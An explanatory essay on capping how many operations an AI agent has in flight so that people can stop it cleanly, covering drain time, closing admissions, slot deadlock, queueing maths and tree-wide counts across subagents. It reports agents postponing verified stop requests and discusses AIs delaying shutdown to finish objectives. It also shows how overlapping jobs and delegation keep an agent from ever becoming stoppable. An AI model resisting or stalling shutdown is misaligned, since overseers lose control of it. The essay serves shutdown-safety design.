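# Limits on how many operations an AI agent may have in progress at once, as a way to keep it stoppable

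## Why an agent might never reach a safe moment to stop, and what a cap is meant to do

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and send messages, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each step. The people responsible for an agent need to be able to stop it, and they often want it to stop at a point where nothing is half-done. A concurrency cap is a hard limit on how many operations the agent may have in progress at once. By keeping that number small, the cap is meant to ensure that the agent is never far from a point where it can stop cleanly.

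An agent might be moving a company's customer database from an old server to a new one. It copies the customers in blocks, and each copy job takes ten minutes. A test then compares the copied block with the original. Once the test passes, the agent sends notices telling those customers, and the firm that bills them, where their accounts now are. At 10:08 a.m., a manager tells the agent to stop as soon as it is safe to do so.

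### What "when it is safe" leaves to the agent

The manager has a good reason for the condition. By 10:08, a copy job that began at 10:00 has moved about four fifths of its customers. Stopping it then would leave one block split across two servers, and new orders from those customers might reach either. Stopping a batch of notices partway would leave some customers with the new payment details and others with the old. Cleaning up could easily take longer than the two minutes the copy job still needed. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to plan for such damage before taking irreversible steps, for instance by backing up data or writing down how to reverse what they did. The European Union's AI Act also refers to bringing a system to a halt in a safe state.

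But the manager's instruction leaves the agent to judge when it is safe to stop. The agent could argue that a block is safe as soon as it has been copied, or only after the test. If the test has to run first, the agent could also argue for or against starting another copy job in the meantime, since the server is idle anyway. Some agents do use this kind of latitude. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a few postponed a stop request they had already verified as genuine because their work was nearly finished.

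### How overlapping jobs keep the moment away

An in-flight operation is an unfinished operation that the agent started, or caused something else to start, and that a sudden halt would leave half-done. The manager is waiting for a quiescent moment, when no operation is in flight.

Suppose the agent starts a ten-minute copy job every six minutes, at 10:00, 10:06, 10:12 and so on. When the order to stop arrives at 10:08, two jobs are running. The first ends at 10:10 and the second at 10:16, but a third starts at 10:12 and runs until 10:22. One or two jobs are always running until the last one ends, which with 200 blocks to move is about twenty hours after the first began. If the work never runs out, as when the agent keeps two databases in sync, there will always be a job running.

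Every copy job in this schedule finishes on time, so a monitor that looks for overdue jobs would find none. Yet whenever the manager asks whether it is safe to stop, the agent can truthfully answer that a job is partway through.

An agent might arrange its work like this to stay switched on, or for the more ordinary reason that it finishes sooner. Engineers routinely start one operation before the previous one has finished so that the waiting times overlap, a technique called pipelining. The same 200 blocks would take more than thirty-three hours if run one at a time. An outside observer couldn't tell which motive the agent had, because both would produce the same behavior with the same timestamps.

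It therefore helps to have a remedy that works without knowing the agent's goal. One is closing admissions, which means letting running operations finish but not allowing new ones to start. If software had closed admissions at 10:08, the 10:06 copy job would have been the last, and no copy job would have been running at 10:16. The time from closing admissions to the next quiescent moment is called the drain time. Here it would be eight minutes, counting only the copy jobs. The tests and notices complicate this, because closing admissions also holds back the test and notices for a block that has just moved.

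### The harness, and why a tool call is not an operation

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) explains that a language model on its own only produces text, and someone has to write a program, called the harness, that sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in the reply, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. A tool call is the model's request for one such action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The harness is the natural place for a cap because the model's tool calls go through it, so it can count them and refuse the next one. If the limit is K and K operations are already in progress, the harness refuses or delays the next request, whatever reason the model gives for it.

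Tool calls are the wrong thing to count, because an operation can keep running after the call that started it has ended. If a ten-minute copy job exceeds the time a harness allows for a single command, the harness can kill the command or move it to the background so that the model can get on with something else. Moving it to the background ends the tool call while the copying continues. A well-built harness keeps a list of such background commands, but faults still occur. In Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, a command with a three-second limit was reported as "timed out" but kept running and completed its effect. When Ctrl-C was pressed during a thirty-second command, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to its end in all three trials. These faults are in one program, tested by its own builder, but Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined the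 stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks and found none that reliably held back work already under way.

An agent can also delegate part of its job to a subagent, which is another agent that it starts. The database agent might start one subagent per region, each with its own copy jobs. A cap then needs a tree-wide count, which covers an agent and everything it started, directly or through subagents. If each agent had a separate count, every new subagent would raise the total number of operations allowed at once. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues more generally that interrupting a group of agents requires reliable tracking of every sub-process that any of them began or delegated.

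### Three things a cap can count

A cap of "at most three operations" needs a definition of "operation" before anyone can program it. The cap could count open tasks, which are pieces of work that the agent or its harness has listed as begun and unfinished. It could count external processes, which are programs running on a machine outside the model. Or it could count pending dependencies, which are things that have yet to happen, or that something else is waiting for, because of what the agent already did. At 10:08 the three counts for the database agent might look like this.

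| What the cap counts | What is open at 10:08 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Open tasks | "Move the customer database" | 1 |
| External processes | Two copy jobs; a test run on the block before them | 3 |
| Pending dependencies | Two batches of notices in the mail queue; a timer that will point the website at the new server at 11:00; a confirmation due from the billing firm | 4 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, but with a cap of three it is under the limit in the first, at the limit in the second and over it in the third.

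The definition of an in-flight operation covers items in all three rows, because it depends on whether a halt would leave something half-done. Pending dependencies are the hardest to count, since their records often sit in systems that the harness does not control. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists many things that can continue an agent's work after the agent is gone, including tasks, child processes, queue records, timers, scheduled jobs, reservations, retry records, webhooks (standing requests that one system notify another when something happens) and credentials that the agent has passed on. These credentials fit none of the three counts, because a credential is permission to start work and can matter later even if no work is in progress.

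In one example, a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, withdraws the agent's access token and sees the local process exit. These steps look sufficient, but a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message that a remote worker can still act on. In the database example, that message would be a batch of notices, sent after the manager had gone home believing that everything had stopped.

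Stopping an agent can also trigger new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that starts a task if it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Whoever shuts the agent down has to disable that task first or, if a service must stay up, put a trusted replacement in place first. A harness that counts only running processes would show zero just before the task starts.

### The shutdown problem

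People worried about how to stop AI systems before agents of this kind existed. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks how to build an advanced AI that safely suspends itself to disk when someone presses a button, and that neither objects to the button nor tries to stop anyone from pressing it. This is difficult because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

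Yudkowsky divides the task in two. The first part is to write a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) whose best attainable outcome is a safe suspension, with no hidden copy left to carry on the old goal. The second is to combine it with the agent's ordinary goals so that the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent the button press. He adds in a parenthesis that suspending may include safely aborting plans in progress, which is the whole difficulty for the database agent.

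Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct or stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases an earlier definition by Soares and colleagues, under which the agent willingly shuts down if someone presses a shutdown button and must not prevent people from pressing it. That definition sets no deadline, so an agent that leaves the button alone and accepts the order at once, but then takes twenty hours to wind down, has arguably complied.

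*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer's paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, discusses this kind of delay. It considers giving a powerful AI the primary goal of being shut down, as a failsafe, and putting the off switch behind a barrier that only a worryingly capable system could get through. One concern is that an AI able to shut itself down might put it off, and might first make large changes in the world so that its shutdown plan could not fail. Conitzer also imagines an AI whose training or higher-level instructions tell it always to complete every objective, and which therefore postpones shutdown until it has done its other task as well as possible. The paper reports no experiments, and the systems it considers are far more capable than one that copies customer records. But the manager faces a very similar problem at 10:08,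 because the agent intends to stop only after finishing its work.

A cap limits how many operations an agent can have in progress at once, but it does not change the agent's goals. It is weaker than corrigibility, though it has the practical advantage of working without anyone having to verify the agent's values. *Core Safety Values* proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after an attacker has altered it, although checking over a limited number of steps is possible. A counter in the harness would still enforce the cap on an altered agent, provided the attacker had not gained access to the harness too.

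*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) discusses penalising an agent for any subagent that people cannot stop. It notes that the penalty would need definitions of "stopped" and of a subagent "originally created by the agent" that leave as few loopholes as possible. Counting operations across an agent and all its subagents requires the same definitions.

### Where the idea of a cap comes from

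No published paper appears to propose a concurrency cap to ensure that an agent reaches a safe moment to stop. The idea combines a counter of operations in progress, taken from software engineering, with shutdown theory's requirement that people be able to stop the agent when they choose.

Limits on concurrent operations are routine in software. The documentation for Pydantic's Python framework for building agents describes a limiter that lets at most ten operations run at once and that several models can share. When the limit is set as a plain number, which is the simplest form, any operations beyond it wait in a queue of unlimited length. This keeps every slot busy, which is usually what a developer wants. But it is nearly the opposite of what a developer needs for stopping an agent, because the next operation in the queue starts as soon as one finishes.

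The closest match to this proposal in the safety literature is a single item in a report for the Australian government, a platform-wide ceiling on the number of concurrent subagents (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*). The report lists it among the controls for cases where someone terminates a supervising agent and its subagents keep running. The others include a shutdown signal that passes down to the subagents and time limits on how long each may run. The report classes the ceiling as a recovery measure, meant to limit the consequences if subagents stay active after the stop.

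If the cap, K, is one, each copy job has to end before the next begins, and the manager can stop the agent in the gap. If K is larger, the cap is meant to limit unfinished work so that once the harness stops admitting new operations, the rest finish soon. The cap could exclude abortable operations, which people can cut off midway with little lasting effect because someone planned in advance how to undo them. A cap of two would not, by itself, have helped the manager, because the six-minute schedule never has more than two copy jobs running, and jobs within that limit can keep overlapping forever.

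## What a cap guarantees, and what it does not

A cap larger than two would not have helped the manager either, even with a time limit on every job. An agent can obey any cap above one, and any time limit on each operation, without ever being idle.

Let N(t) be the number of operations in flight at time t. An operation that starts at time s and finishes at time f counts from s up to, but not including, f. A cap of K keeps N(t) at or below K at every moment, as if the agent had K slots that each hold one operation at most. With a time limit of D, every operation finishes within D of starting. The manager is waiting for a time when N(t) = 0.

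### Two slots are enough to stay busy forever

Suppose every job takes ten minutes and the agent starts one every nine minutes. The first job runs from minute 0 to minute 10, the second from 9 to 19, and the third from 18 to 28. Each job starts a minute before the previous one ends, so N(t) never reaches zero. The first job ends eight minutes before the third begins, and this pattern repeats, so N(t) never exceeds two. The agent can therefore keep to the cap and the time limit forever without reaching a quiescent moment.

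In general, let each job last D minutes, and let the agent start one every p minutes, where p is less than D but at least half of D. Each job is still running when the next one begins, because p is less than D, but has ended by the time the second job after it begins, because 2p is at least D. N(t) is therefore always one or two, so this schedule stays within any cap K of two or more. A shorter time limit doesn't prevent this either, since with one-minute jobs the agent can start one every 54 seconds.

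The overlap can also be tiny. If jobs take 600 seconds and the agent starts one every 599 seconds, it uses its second slot for one second in every ten minutes. It finishes only about 0.2% sooner than with a single slot, and a chart of N(t) would be almost flat at one. A similar pattern occurs in the readers–writers problem in computer science, where overlapping readers of a file can keep a writer waiting forever.

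### One slot gives a boundary, which may have no length

With a cap of one, a second operation cannot start until the first has finished. At most one operation is in progress at any time, and it will finish within D, the maximum duration of an operation. There is therefore a boundary between operations at least once in every period of length D.

But the boundary between jobs may have no length. If the harness starts each job at the instant the last one ends, ten-minute jobs run from 0 to 10, from 10 to 20 and so on, and N(t) is one at every moment. On a real machine there might be a gap of a few milliseconds, which is too short for a manager watching a screen to use. A limiter that feeds its single slot from a queue, as Pydantic's simplest one would, runs jobs back to back in this way.

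To make the boundary usable, the harness has to keep the slot empty while it checks for a stop order, and leave it empty if it finds one. If a stop order arrives after the check but before the next operation starts, the harness starts the operation anyway, and the manager has to wait for it to finish. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition. *Solutions to the Dining Philosopher problem*, a set of course notes from St. Olaf College, traces such faults to the gap between checking something and acting on the check. One remedy in the notes is to have a single process handle all the requests, so that nothing can come in between. In a harness, the process that admits operations would also receive the stop orders, and it would handle one message at a time. A stop order would then come either before an admission, which it blocks, or after it, in which case the manager waits at most D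 for that one operation to finish.

The pause can be short. A harness that held the slot empty for five seconds after every ten-minute job would leave the agent idle about 0.8% of the time. Five seconds is plenty for an automatic check, but not for a person to notice the pause and intervene.

A boundary's usefulness also depends on how operations are defined. If a copy job and its test count as two operations, a boundary falls between them, and a manager who stops the agent there is left with an untested block. If they count as one, the boundary comes after the test, but D then has to cover both.

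### Closing admissions works with any number of slots

A harness that keeps its only slot empty after a stop order no longer starts new operations. It can do the same with any number of slots, without waiting for a boundary between operations.

Suppose the harness stops admitting new operations at time c. Every operation in flight at that moment started at or before c, so it finishes by c + D. Nothing starts after c, so N(c + D) = 0. This argument does not depend on the cap K, so an agent is guaranteed to reach a quiescent moment within D whether it has one operation in flight or a thousand.

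The argument requires both closing admissions and limiting how long each job can run. If admissions stay open, the nine-minute schedule satisfies the time limit, but N(t) never reaches zero. Without a time limit, a single job that hangs keeps N(t) above zero forever, even with a cap of one.

People sometimes want a quiescent moment even when nobody has given a stop order, for example to take a clean backup. The harness could close admissions once an hour and reopen them when N(t) reaches zero. With ten-minute jobs, every hour would then contain a quiescent moment, but throughput would fall somewhat.

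Ordinary software can already refuse new tasks in this way. Python's standard library includes *concurrent.futures*, which runs tasks in parallel using a fixed pool of workers. Once a programmer calls the pool's "shutdown" command, any attempt to submit another task raises an error. By default, the command returns only when all the accepted work is done. It has no setting for how long that may take, so the time limit has to come from somewhere else.

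Closing a Python task pool to new submissions doesn't stop the tasks already in its queue, which still run unless the programmer sets an option to cancel them. Suppose forty copy jobs are queued behind two that are running, and each takes up to ten minutes. The running jobs can take ten minutes to finish and the queued jobs another twenty rounds of ten minutes, for a total of three and a half hours. With Q jobs in the queue, K slots and a maximum of D per job, the drain time can be as long as D × (Q/K + 1), with Q/K rounded up. The limit returns to D only if queued jobs are also kept from starting, as they are when the programmer cancels the queue.

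The bound also holds only if operations actually end within D, or if they are abortable and the harness undoes the ones that overrun. Crossing an operation off the harness's list after ten minutes is not enough, because it may still be running, like the command that Joshi's harness reported as timed out, or it may have died in the middle of a block. In either case, it has not finished in the sense that matters to the manager. If undoing an operation takes at most U, the bound becomes D + U. For example, a copy job that hits its ten-minute limit and takes three minutes to roll back would be undone thirteen minutes after it started.

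### What the size of the cap still changes

K does not affect the guarantee, but it limits how many operations can be left half-done if the manager can't wait and has to cut the agent off at once because it is doing harm. The company would have at most two split blocks to repair with a cap of two, but could have as many as twenty with a cap of twenty.

K also affects how long draining usually takes, as opposed to the longest it can take. Draining finishes when the last running operation ends, and the last of twenty operations tends to end later than the last of two. How much later depends on how much the durations vary.

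If K jobs are running, each takes exactly ten minutes, and they are at random, unrelated points in their ten minutes, the average drain time is 10 × K/(K + 1) minutes. This is five minutes for one job and rises towards ten as K grows.

The effect is larger when durations vary a lot. A common model is the exponential distribution, in which most jobs are short, a few are very long, and the time that a job has already run tells you nothing about how much longer it will take. Sheffield, in *Exponential random variables*, a lecture for a probability course at MIT, works out the equivalent case for radioactive particles, asking how long it takes until the last of n has decayed. With K jobs running, each averaging ten minutes, the first to finish takes 10/K minutes on average. The K − 1 jobs that are left have the same prospects as when they started, so the next one takes another 10/(K − 1) minutes.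 This goes on until one job is left, which takes ten minutes by itself. The expected drain time is the sum of these waits:

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) minutes.

The table assumes that all K slots are full when admissions close and that the jobs' durations are independent of one another.

| Cap (K) | Most operations left half-done by a sudden halt | Average drain time, every job exactly 10 minutes | Average drain time, exponential with mean 10 minutes | Chance that an exponential drain exceeds an hour |
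|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 min | 10.0 min | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.7 min | 15.0 min | 0.5% |
| 6 | 6 | 8.6 min | 24.5 min | 1.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 9.5 min | 36.0 min | 4.8% |

Expected drain time grows slowly with K. For large caps, each doubling adds about seven minutes, so cutting a cap from forty to twenty would shorten the manager's expected wait by about that much and halve the possible mess. Individual waits vary widely. The variance Sheffield gives implies a standard deviation of 10 minutes for one job and a little under 13 for twenty.

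The exponential distribution has no maximum, so the last column isn't zero. If an agent's operations really followed this distribution, there would be no D. After closing admissions, the manager could estimate how long the remaining operations would take on average, but not a time by which they were all certain to have finished.

Copy jobs probably fit the fixed-length column better, since a job that has moved four fifths of its customers is close to done. Waiting for the billing firm to confirm a change may fit the exponential column better. In both cases, the operations are probably not independent. Jobs that share a server all slow down when the server does, so they may miss their time limit together.

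### When one operation has to start another

The proof for closing admissions assumed that an operation, once started, can finish. Some operations can finish only by starting others. Suppose the harness treats "move one block" as a single operation, which starts a copy job, waits for it, starts the test, waits again and then sends the notices. This operation is the parent, and the operations that it starts are its children. The parent keeps its slot while it waits, because stopping it suddenly would leave the block half-moved.

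Now suppose K is two and the agent starts two parents, filling both slots. Each parent requests a copy job and cannot finish without it, but the harness makes both requests wait because N(t) is already two. No copy job can start until a parent finishes, so N(t) stays at two forever and the cap itself prevents quiescence.

This slot deadlock is a familiar bug in ordinary software, where programmers usually call it thread-starvation deadlock (a thread is one of the workers that run a program's tasks). A Java coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University describes a pool of six threads, all occupied by tasks that validate inputs. Each task submits a subtask to clean up its input and waits for the result, but no thread is free to run the subtasks. The shutdown command can't close the pool either, because it still has active tasks. In a pool with one thread,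 a single task that waits for its own subtask is enough to cause the deadlock. Python's documentation shows a function that hangs forever because it waits for a calculation that only its own thread could run.

The bug is easy to miss in testing. With five inputs, SEI's program would finish, because one thread would be left to run the five subtasks one after another. A sixth input occupies that thread, and the program freezes. The secure coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes how, in Python, such a program runs indefinitely because no worker can finish and take a waiting task from the queue.

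A harness that stops admitting new operations can cause the same trouble even when there are plenty of slots, because it also blocks the children of parents that are already running. In Python, submitting a child after the shutdown command raises an error, so its parent may fail partway through. If a harness held the request back instead, the parent would wait forever.

During a drain, the harness must therefore refuse new parent operations but still accept the children of running ones. Suppose that in the manager's case a test takes four minutes and the notices take two. The last copy job still ends at 10:16, and the test and notices for that block are done by 10:22. The drain takes fourteen minutes instead of eight, but nobody has to clean up an untested block. The time limit must then cover a parent together with everything it starts, or a parent could keep running by starting one child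 after another. The harness must also be able to distinguish between children the parent needs and new work labeled as a child, which is harder when subagents do the delegating.

### Ways to avoid slot deadlock

According to a comment on SEI's page, a pool is safe exactly when it has more threads than the largest number of tasks that can be waiting for other tasks. If at most W operations can be waiting and K is at least W + 1, then whenever all the slots are full, at least one operation isn't waiting and will finish and free its slot. But SEI also points out that a suitable size may be difficult or impossible to determine, and that an untrusted caller can overwhelm a large pool by supplying more inputs. An agent that decides how many parents to start is in the same position as that caller, so the harness would need a second, lower limit on parents.

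Another fix is to run the child in its parent's slot. SEI's corrected program does this by cleaning up each input in the same thread that validates it. This works even with a cap of one, but each slot then covers a whole block's work, so D has to be longer.

SEI also offers a compromise: when the pool is full, a subtask runs in the thread that submitted it. SEI says this would fail if tasks were held up for some other reason, such as waiting for a network, which agents do constantly. A commenter on the page questions whether it prevents the deadlock at all, since the pool still has a fixed maximum of ten threads. After the pool is told to shut down, Java also discards the subtask instead of running it, so the parent task is again left without its subtask.

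Programmers often prefer to have the parent give up its slot while it waits. This removes the deadlock, but it is the worst fix for a cap meant to keep an agent stoppable, because a waiting parent is still half-done. An agent could have fifty half-moved blocks, all waiting for copy jobs, while the harness counted only the two copy jobs that were running.

### Why a cap prevents deadlock among the dining philosophers

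A cap can also guarantee that deadlock never happens. In Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, five philosophers share a round table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. If all five sit down and pick up the chopstick on their left, each waits forever for the one on the right. If at most four may sit at once, at least one of them can always get both chopsticks, eat, and put them down for the others.

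ThreadMentor's *The Dining Philosophers Problem with Four Chairs*, from a teaching package for concurrent programming, solves this by letting at most four of the five philosophers sit down at once. The solution works for any number of philosophers N if at most N − 1 may sit. Suppose that the seated philosophers are deadlocked. Nobody is eating, so nobody holds two chopsticks. Each philosopher picks up the left chopstick first, so one who holds none must be waiting for the left one. The neighbour on that side would have to be holding it as a second chopstick, and would therefore be eating. So everyone seated holds a left chopstick and is waiting for the right one, which the neighbour on the right must hold. That neighbour is therefore also seated and waiting. Repeating this argument around the table shows that all N philosophers are seated, which the cap forbids.

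Imperial College London's *Dining Philosophers* models the same idea in a form that a computer can check for deadlock. A footman lets a philosopher sit only if fewer than N − 1 are already seated.

A cap can prevent deadlock when operations compete for some other resource, but it can cause deadlock when they wait for the slots themselves. In the dining philosophers problem, N philosophers compete for chopsticks, and letting at most N − 1 of them compete at once prevents deadlock. In a slot deadlock, parent operations hold slots while waiting for more slots for their children, so a lower cap makes deadlock more likely. An agent's operations can be in both situations at once. Two jobs that lock the same two database tables in opposite orders can deadlock under a cap of two but are safe under a cap of one. If each job must also start a child in a separate slot and wait for it, then under a cap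 of one the first job waits forever, because it holds the only slot.

In the dining philosophers problem, the footman's cap on how many philosophers may sit at once ensures that somebody can always eat, but it does not guarantee that the table will ever be empty. Philosophers can keep sitting down before others get up, just as copy jobs can overlap. ThreadMentor also notes that an individual philosopher may still starve.

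A different solution to the same problem does carry over to slots. In the St. Olaf College notes, a waiter hands out the chopsticks. When only one is left, he gives it only to a philosopher who already has one, because that philosopher can then eat and return both. A harness could likewise give the last free slot only to an operation that can finish without starting another. Parents could then never fill all K slots, and their children would take turns in the last one.

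When children can have children of their own, the harness has to keep more slots free. If an operation may have a chain of up to h further operations below it, each starting the next, the harness lets it begin only if h slots would still be free afterwards. This rules out slot deadlock. Suppose every operation in flight were waiting for a child to start, and let m be the length of the shortest chain below any of them. Whichever of them began last left at least m slots free, and anything admitted later has finished, so at least m slots are free now. The operation with the shortest chain is waiting for a child whose own chain is at most m − 1, so the child needs one slot for itself and m − 1 to spare. It can start, which contradicts the assumption that everything was stuck. The rule needs K to be at least h + 1, and it fails if the agent understates how deep its work will go.

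### How often an agent is idle by chance

Even if the harness doesn't guarantee idle moments, an agent that answers requests from other people may be idle quite often, and queueing theory gives formulas for how often. The usual model assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, independently of one another and of what the agent is doing (a Poisson process), and that their durations are independent too. The offered load, a, is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean duration. If a request comes every 12.5 minutes on average and takes ten minutes on average, then a = 0.8.

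| Arrangement | Share of time idle | When a = 0.8 | Average unbroken busy spell | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | e^(−a) | 45% | 15 min | 0% |
| Cap of one, excess refused | 1/(1 + a) | 56% | 10 min | 44% |
| Cap of one, excess queued | 1 − a | 20% | 50 min | 0% |

The University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012) derives the first and last of these formulas. Without a cap, a request that arrived u minutes ago is still in flight only if it takes longer than u minutes. Adding up the chances of this over all past arrivals gives an average of a operations in flight. The number in flight follows the Poisson distribution, so the chance of zero is e^(−a). Only the mean duration matters, so jobs of exactly ten minutes and jobs of varying length averaging ten minutes give the same 45%. With one slot and a queue, an average of 0.8 minutes of work arrives each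 minute, so the agent has to be busy 80% of the time to keep up. This formula also holds for any distribution of durations, but only if a is less than one.

When the harness refuses excess work, the agent waits 12.5 minutes on average for a request and then takes ten minutes to handle it, so it is idle 56% of the time.

With a cap of one and a queue, the agent is idle for less than half as much of the time as with no cap. The same work takes longer because the waiting times no longer overlap. Refusing operations above the cap instead of queueing them does increase idle time, but only because the agent never does 44% of the work.

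With larger caps these differences soon shrink. If the harness refuses excess work, the idle share with K slots is

1/(1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^K/K!),

where K! means 1 × 2 × … × K. For a cap of two this comes to 47%. If it queues the excess, the last term in the brackets is multiplied by K/(K − a), which gives 43% for a cap of two. The queueing formula requires exponential durations when K is more than one, and a has to be less than K.

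Load affects how long a system stays busy much more than the cap does. Ferreira and Filipe (2017), in *In the Search for the Infinite Servers Queue with Poisson Arrivals*, study the busy spells of a system without a cap, which are the stretches between idle moments. An idle spell lasts until the next request arrives, and the system is idle for a fraction e^(−a) of the time, so the average busy spell is (e^a − 1) divided by the arrival rate. That is about 15 minutes at a = 0.8, nearly five hours if a ten-minute request arrives every two minutes, and a little over fifteen days if one arrives every minute.

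Waiting does not help much at such loads. Ferreira and Filipe find that once a reaches about ten, the busy spells for jobs of constant length closely follow an exponential distribution, in which the time remaining does not depend on the time already spent. A manager who had waited a week for the agent to become idle on its own would still expect to wait about fifteen more days.

If stop orders come at random times, the chance that one finds the agent idle equals the idle share. The two can differ if the orders come at regular times. In an example from the University of Bristol notes, customers arrive exactly two minutes apart, and each needs a random time of up to two minutes. The server is busy half the time, yet every customer finds it free. Stop orders could instead always find the agent busy. If an agent started a ten-minute job at the start of every quarter of an hour, it would be idle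 for a third of the time, but a manager who always checked at five past the hour would never find it idle.

These percentages don't apply to an agent that always has its next job ready. With one slot, such an agent is idle only when the harness makes it wait between jobs. With two or more, it can refill each slot while another is still busy, so it is never idle unless it is barred from starting new jobs. The database agent is in this position from its first block until it runs out of blocks to start.

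## How delegation and redefinition can empty a cap of meaning

Closing admissions brings an agent to a quiescent moment within D only if the harness can refuse every new operation. N(t) in the proof is the actual number of operations in progress, but a harness can cap only the operations it counts. Delegation can make the actual number much larger than the count, and so can a change in what the agent or the harness treats as one operation.

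### A separate limit for each agent

Suppose a harness lets each agent have at most six subagents at once, and subagents may start their own, down to a third layer. The first agent can start 6, those 6 can start 36, and those 36 can start 216, for a total of 258 subagents without any agent exceeding its limit. A limit of six across the whole tree would allow at most six subagents, however they were arranged.

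If the limit covers all operations, not just subagents, each of the 216 agents in the bottom layer can run six copy jobs. That allows 1,296 jobs in total, more than enough to have all 200 of the company's blocks half-copied at once.

Limiting the layers of delegation keeps the total number of subagents much closer to the cap. In *Sema Code* (2026), a framework for building coding agents into other software, the main agent can create subagents but these cannot create more, so a limit of six subagents per agent would allow six in total. If those six could each create six more, the total would be 42. Anthropic's coding agent allows three layers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and has a default limit of twenty concurrent subagents, which one mode does not enforce. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings, including ones on depth, irreversible effects and computing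 cost. Software outside the agent sets them at the start of a session, checks every proposed action against them, and can only lower them as authority passes down the chain. None of the six limits how many operations are in progress at once, although the ceiling on irreversible effects would reduce some of the damage from a sudden halt.

Separate counts also remove the guarantee, which a cap of one gave, of a quiescent moment between operations. For example, two subagents might each have a cap of one and run ten-minute jobs with two-minute gaps. The first works from minute 0 to 10, from 12 to 22 and so on, and the second from 6 to 16, from 18 to 28 and so on. Each is idle for two minutes in every twelve, but the other is always working then, so the pair is never quiescent.

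If both subagents' harnesses receive a stop order, neither refills its slot, and the pair stops once its current operations finish. The order therefore has to reach every agent in the tree, and the bound becomes D plus the time the order takes to reach the last one. *Sema Code* gives all its agents a shared abort signal that halts the whole tree. An abort interrupts operations partway through, but a harness could use the same kind of shared signal to tell every agent to finish its current operations and start nothing new.

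### One count for the whole tree

Linux already keeps a tree-wide count of processes. An administrator can put a program in a control group, and whatever the program starts joins the same group or one nested inside it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* explains that a group's count includes every process in the groups nested inside it, and that the strictest limit in the hierarchy applies. Once the count reaches the limit, any attempt to start another process fails with an error. In the documentation's example, a parent group has a limit of two and a child group has no limit. When the parent group is full, moving its shell into the child group doesn't let the shell start more processes, because the parent's limit still applies.

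Lowering the limit below the current count blocks new processes but leaves the running ones alone. An administrator can therefore stop a whole tree of programs from starting new processes by setting one limit to zero. The drawback is that a running parent that still needs a child process gets an error too, as happens in Python's pool after its shutdown command. The kernel also doesn't apply the limit when someone moves existing processes between groups, so the agent must not have permission to move them.

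The kernel counts only processes on its own machine. If the agents run on several machines, the harness can divide the cap among them. With a cap of six, the database agent might keep two slots and give two to each of two subagents, which could divide theirs further. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves a theorem that covers this kind of division. If every agent's own use plus its children's budgets stays within its own budget, the whole tree stays within the first agent's budget, however often the agents retry. The proof starts with the agents that have no children, which stay within their budgets because software tracks their use and enforces the limit. It then moves up the tree. A parent and all the agents below it together use at most the parent's own use plus its children's budgets, and the rule keeps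 that sum within the parent's budget.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) tested such a rule on a chain of three agents that research a topic, analyze the findings and write a report. In 50 trials, the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that the monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget because its usage isn't known in advance. A count of slots avoids this problem when each call starts one operation and so needs one slot, but not when one command can start twenty programs.

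A share of the cap also can't be just a number in a message, because software can copy it. Suppose the harness gives a subagent two slots, loses contact with it, and gives the same two slots to a replacement. If the first subagent is still running, four operations can run on two slots. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* deals with this by transferring credit that only one agent can hold at a time, and its accounts include external effects with uncertain outcomes. For a cap, the cautious equivalent is to count the lost subagent's slots as occupied until the harness confirms that the subagent's work has ended.

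Tree-wide counting brings back slot deadlock, because subagents and their jobs use the same slots. With six subagents running under a cap of six, none can start a copy job. The harness would have to reserve some slots, as it does when children can have children of their own.

### Work handed to outsiders

The database agent can also hand work to someone outside the tree. It might ask the billing firm to update its records, or email a technician to replace a disk that evening. The harness counts the request only while the call lasts, which may be a second. The count then falls, even though the firm or the technician has barely begun. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers groups of agents that hire people for narrow or physical tasks while the agents keep setting the objectives. A count of processes would not include those people's work.

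The operator may not be able to stop such work either. *Safe AI Evaluation* points out that a shutdown reaches only activity still under the evaluator's control, and can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system. From the legal side, Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that many actors share control over an AI agent's work, so halting it in one place may not halt what it started elsewhere. Perez had two language models code reports of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority.

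The best remedy is probably to count at the tool boundary, where requests leave the harness. The harness opens an entry when it sends a request and closes it only when the recipient confirms that the work is done. At 10:08 the manager would then see the billing firm's update as open. This works for services that report completion, but many services confirm only that they received the request, and the technician may never reply. If entries stay open until somebody confirms, unanswered emails fill the cap and the agent can't start anything new. If the harness drops them after a day, the count can return to zero even though the old disk has been removed and no new one has been installed.

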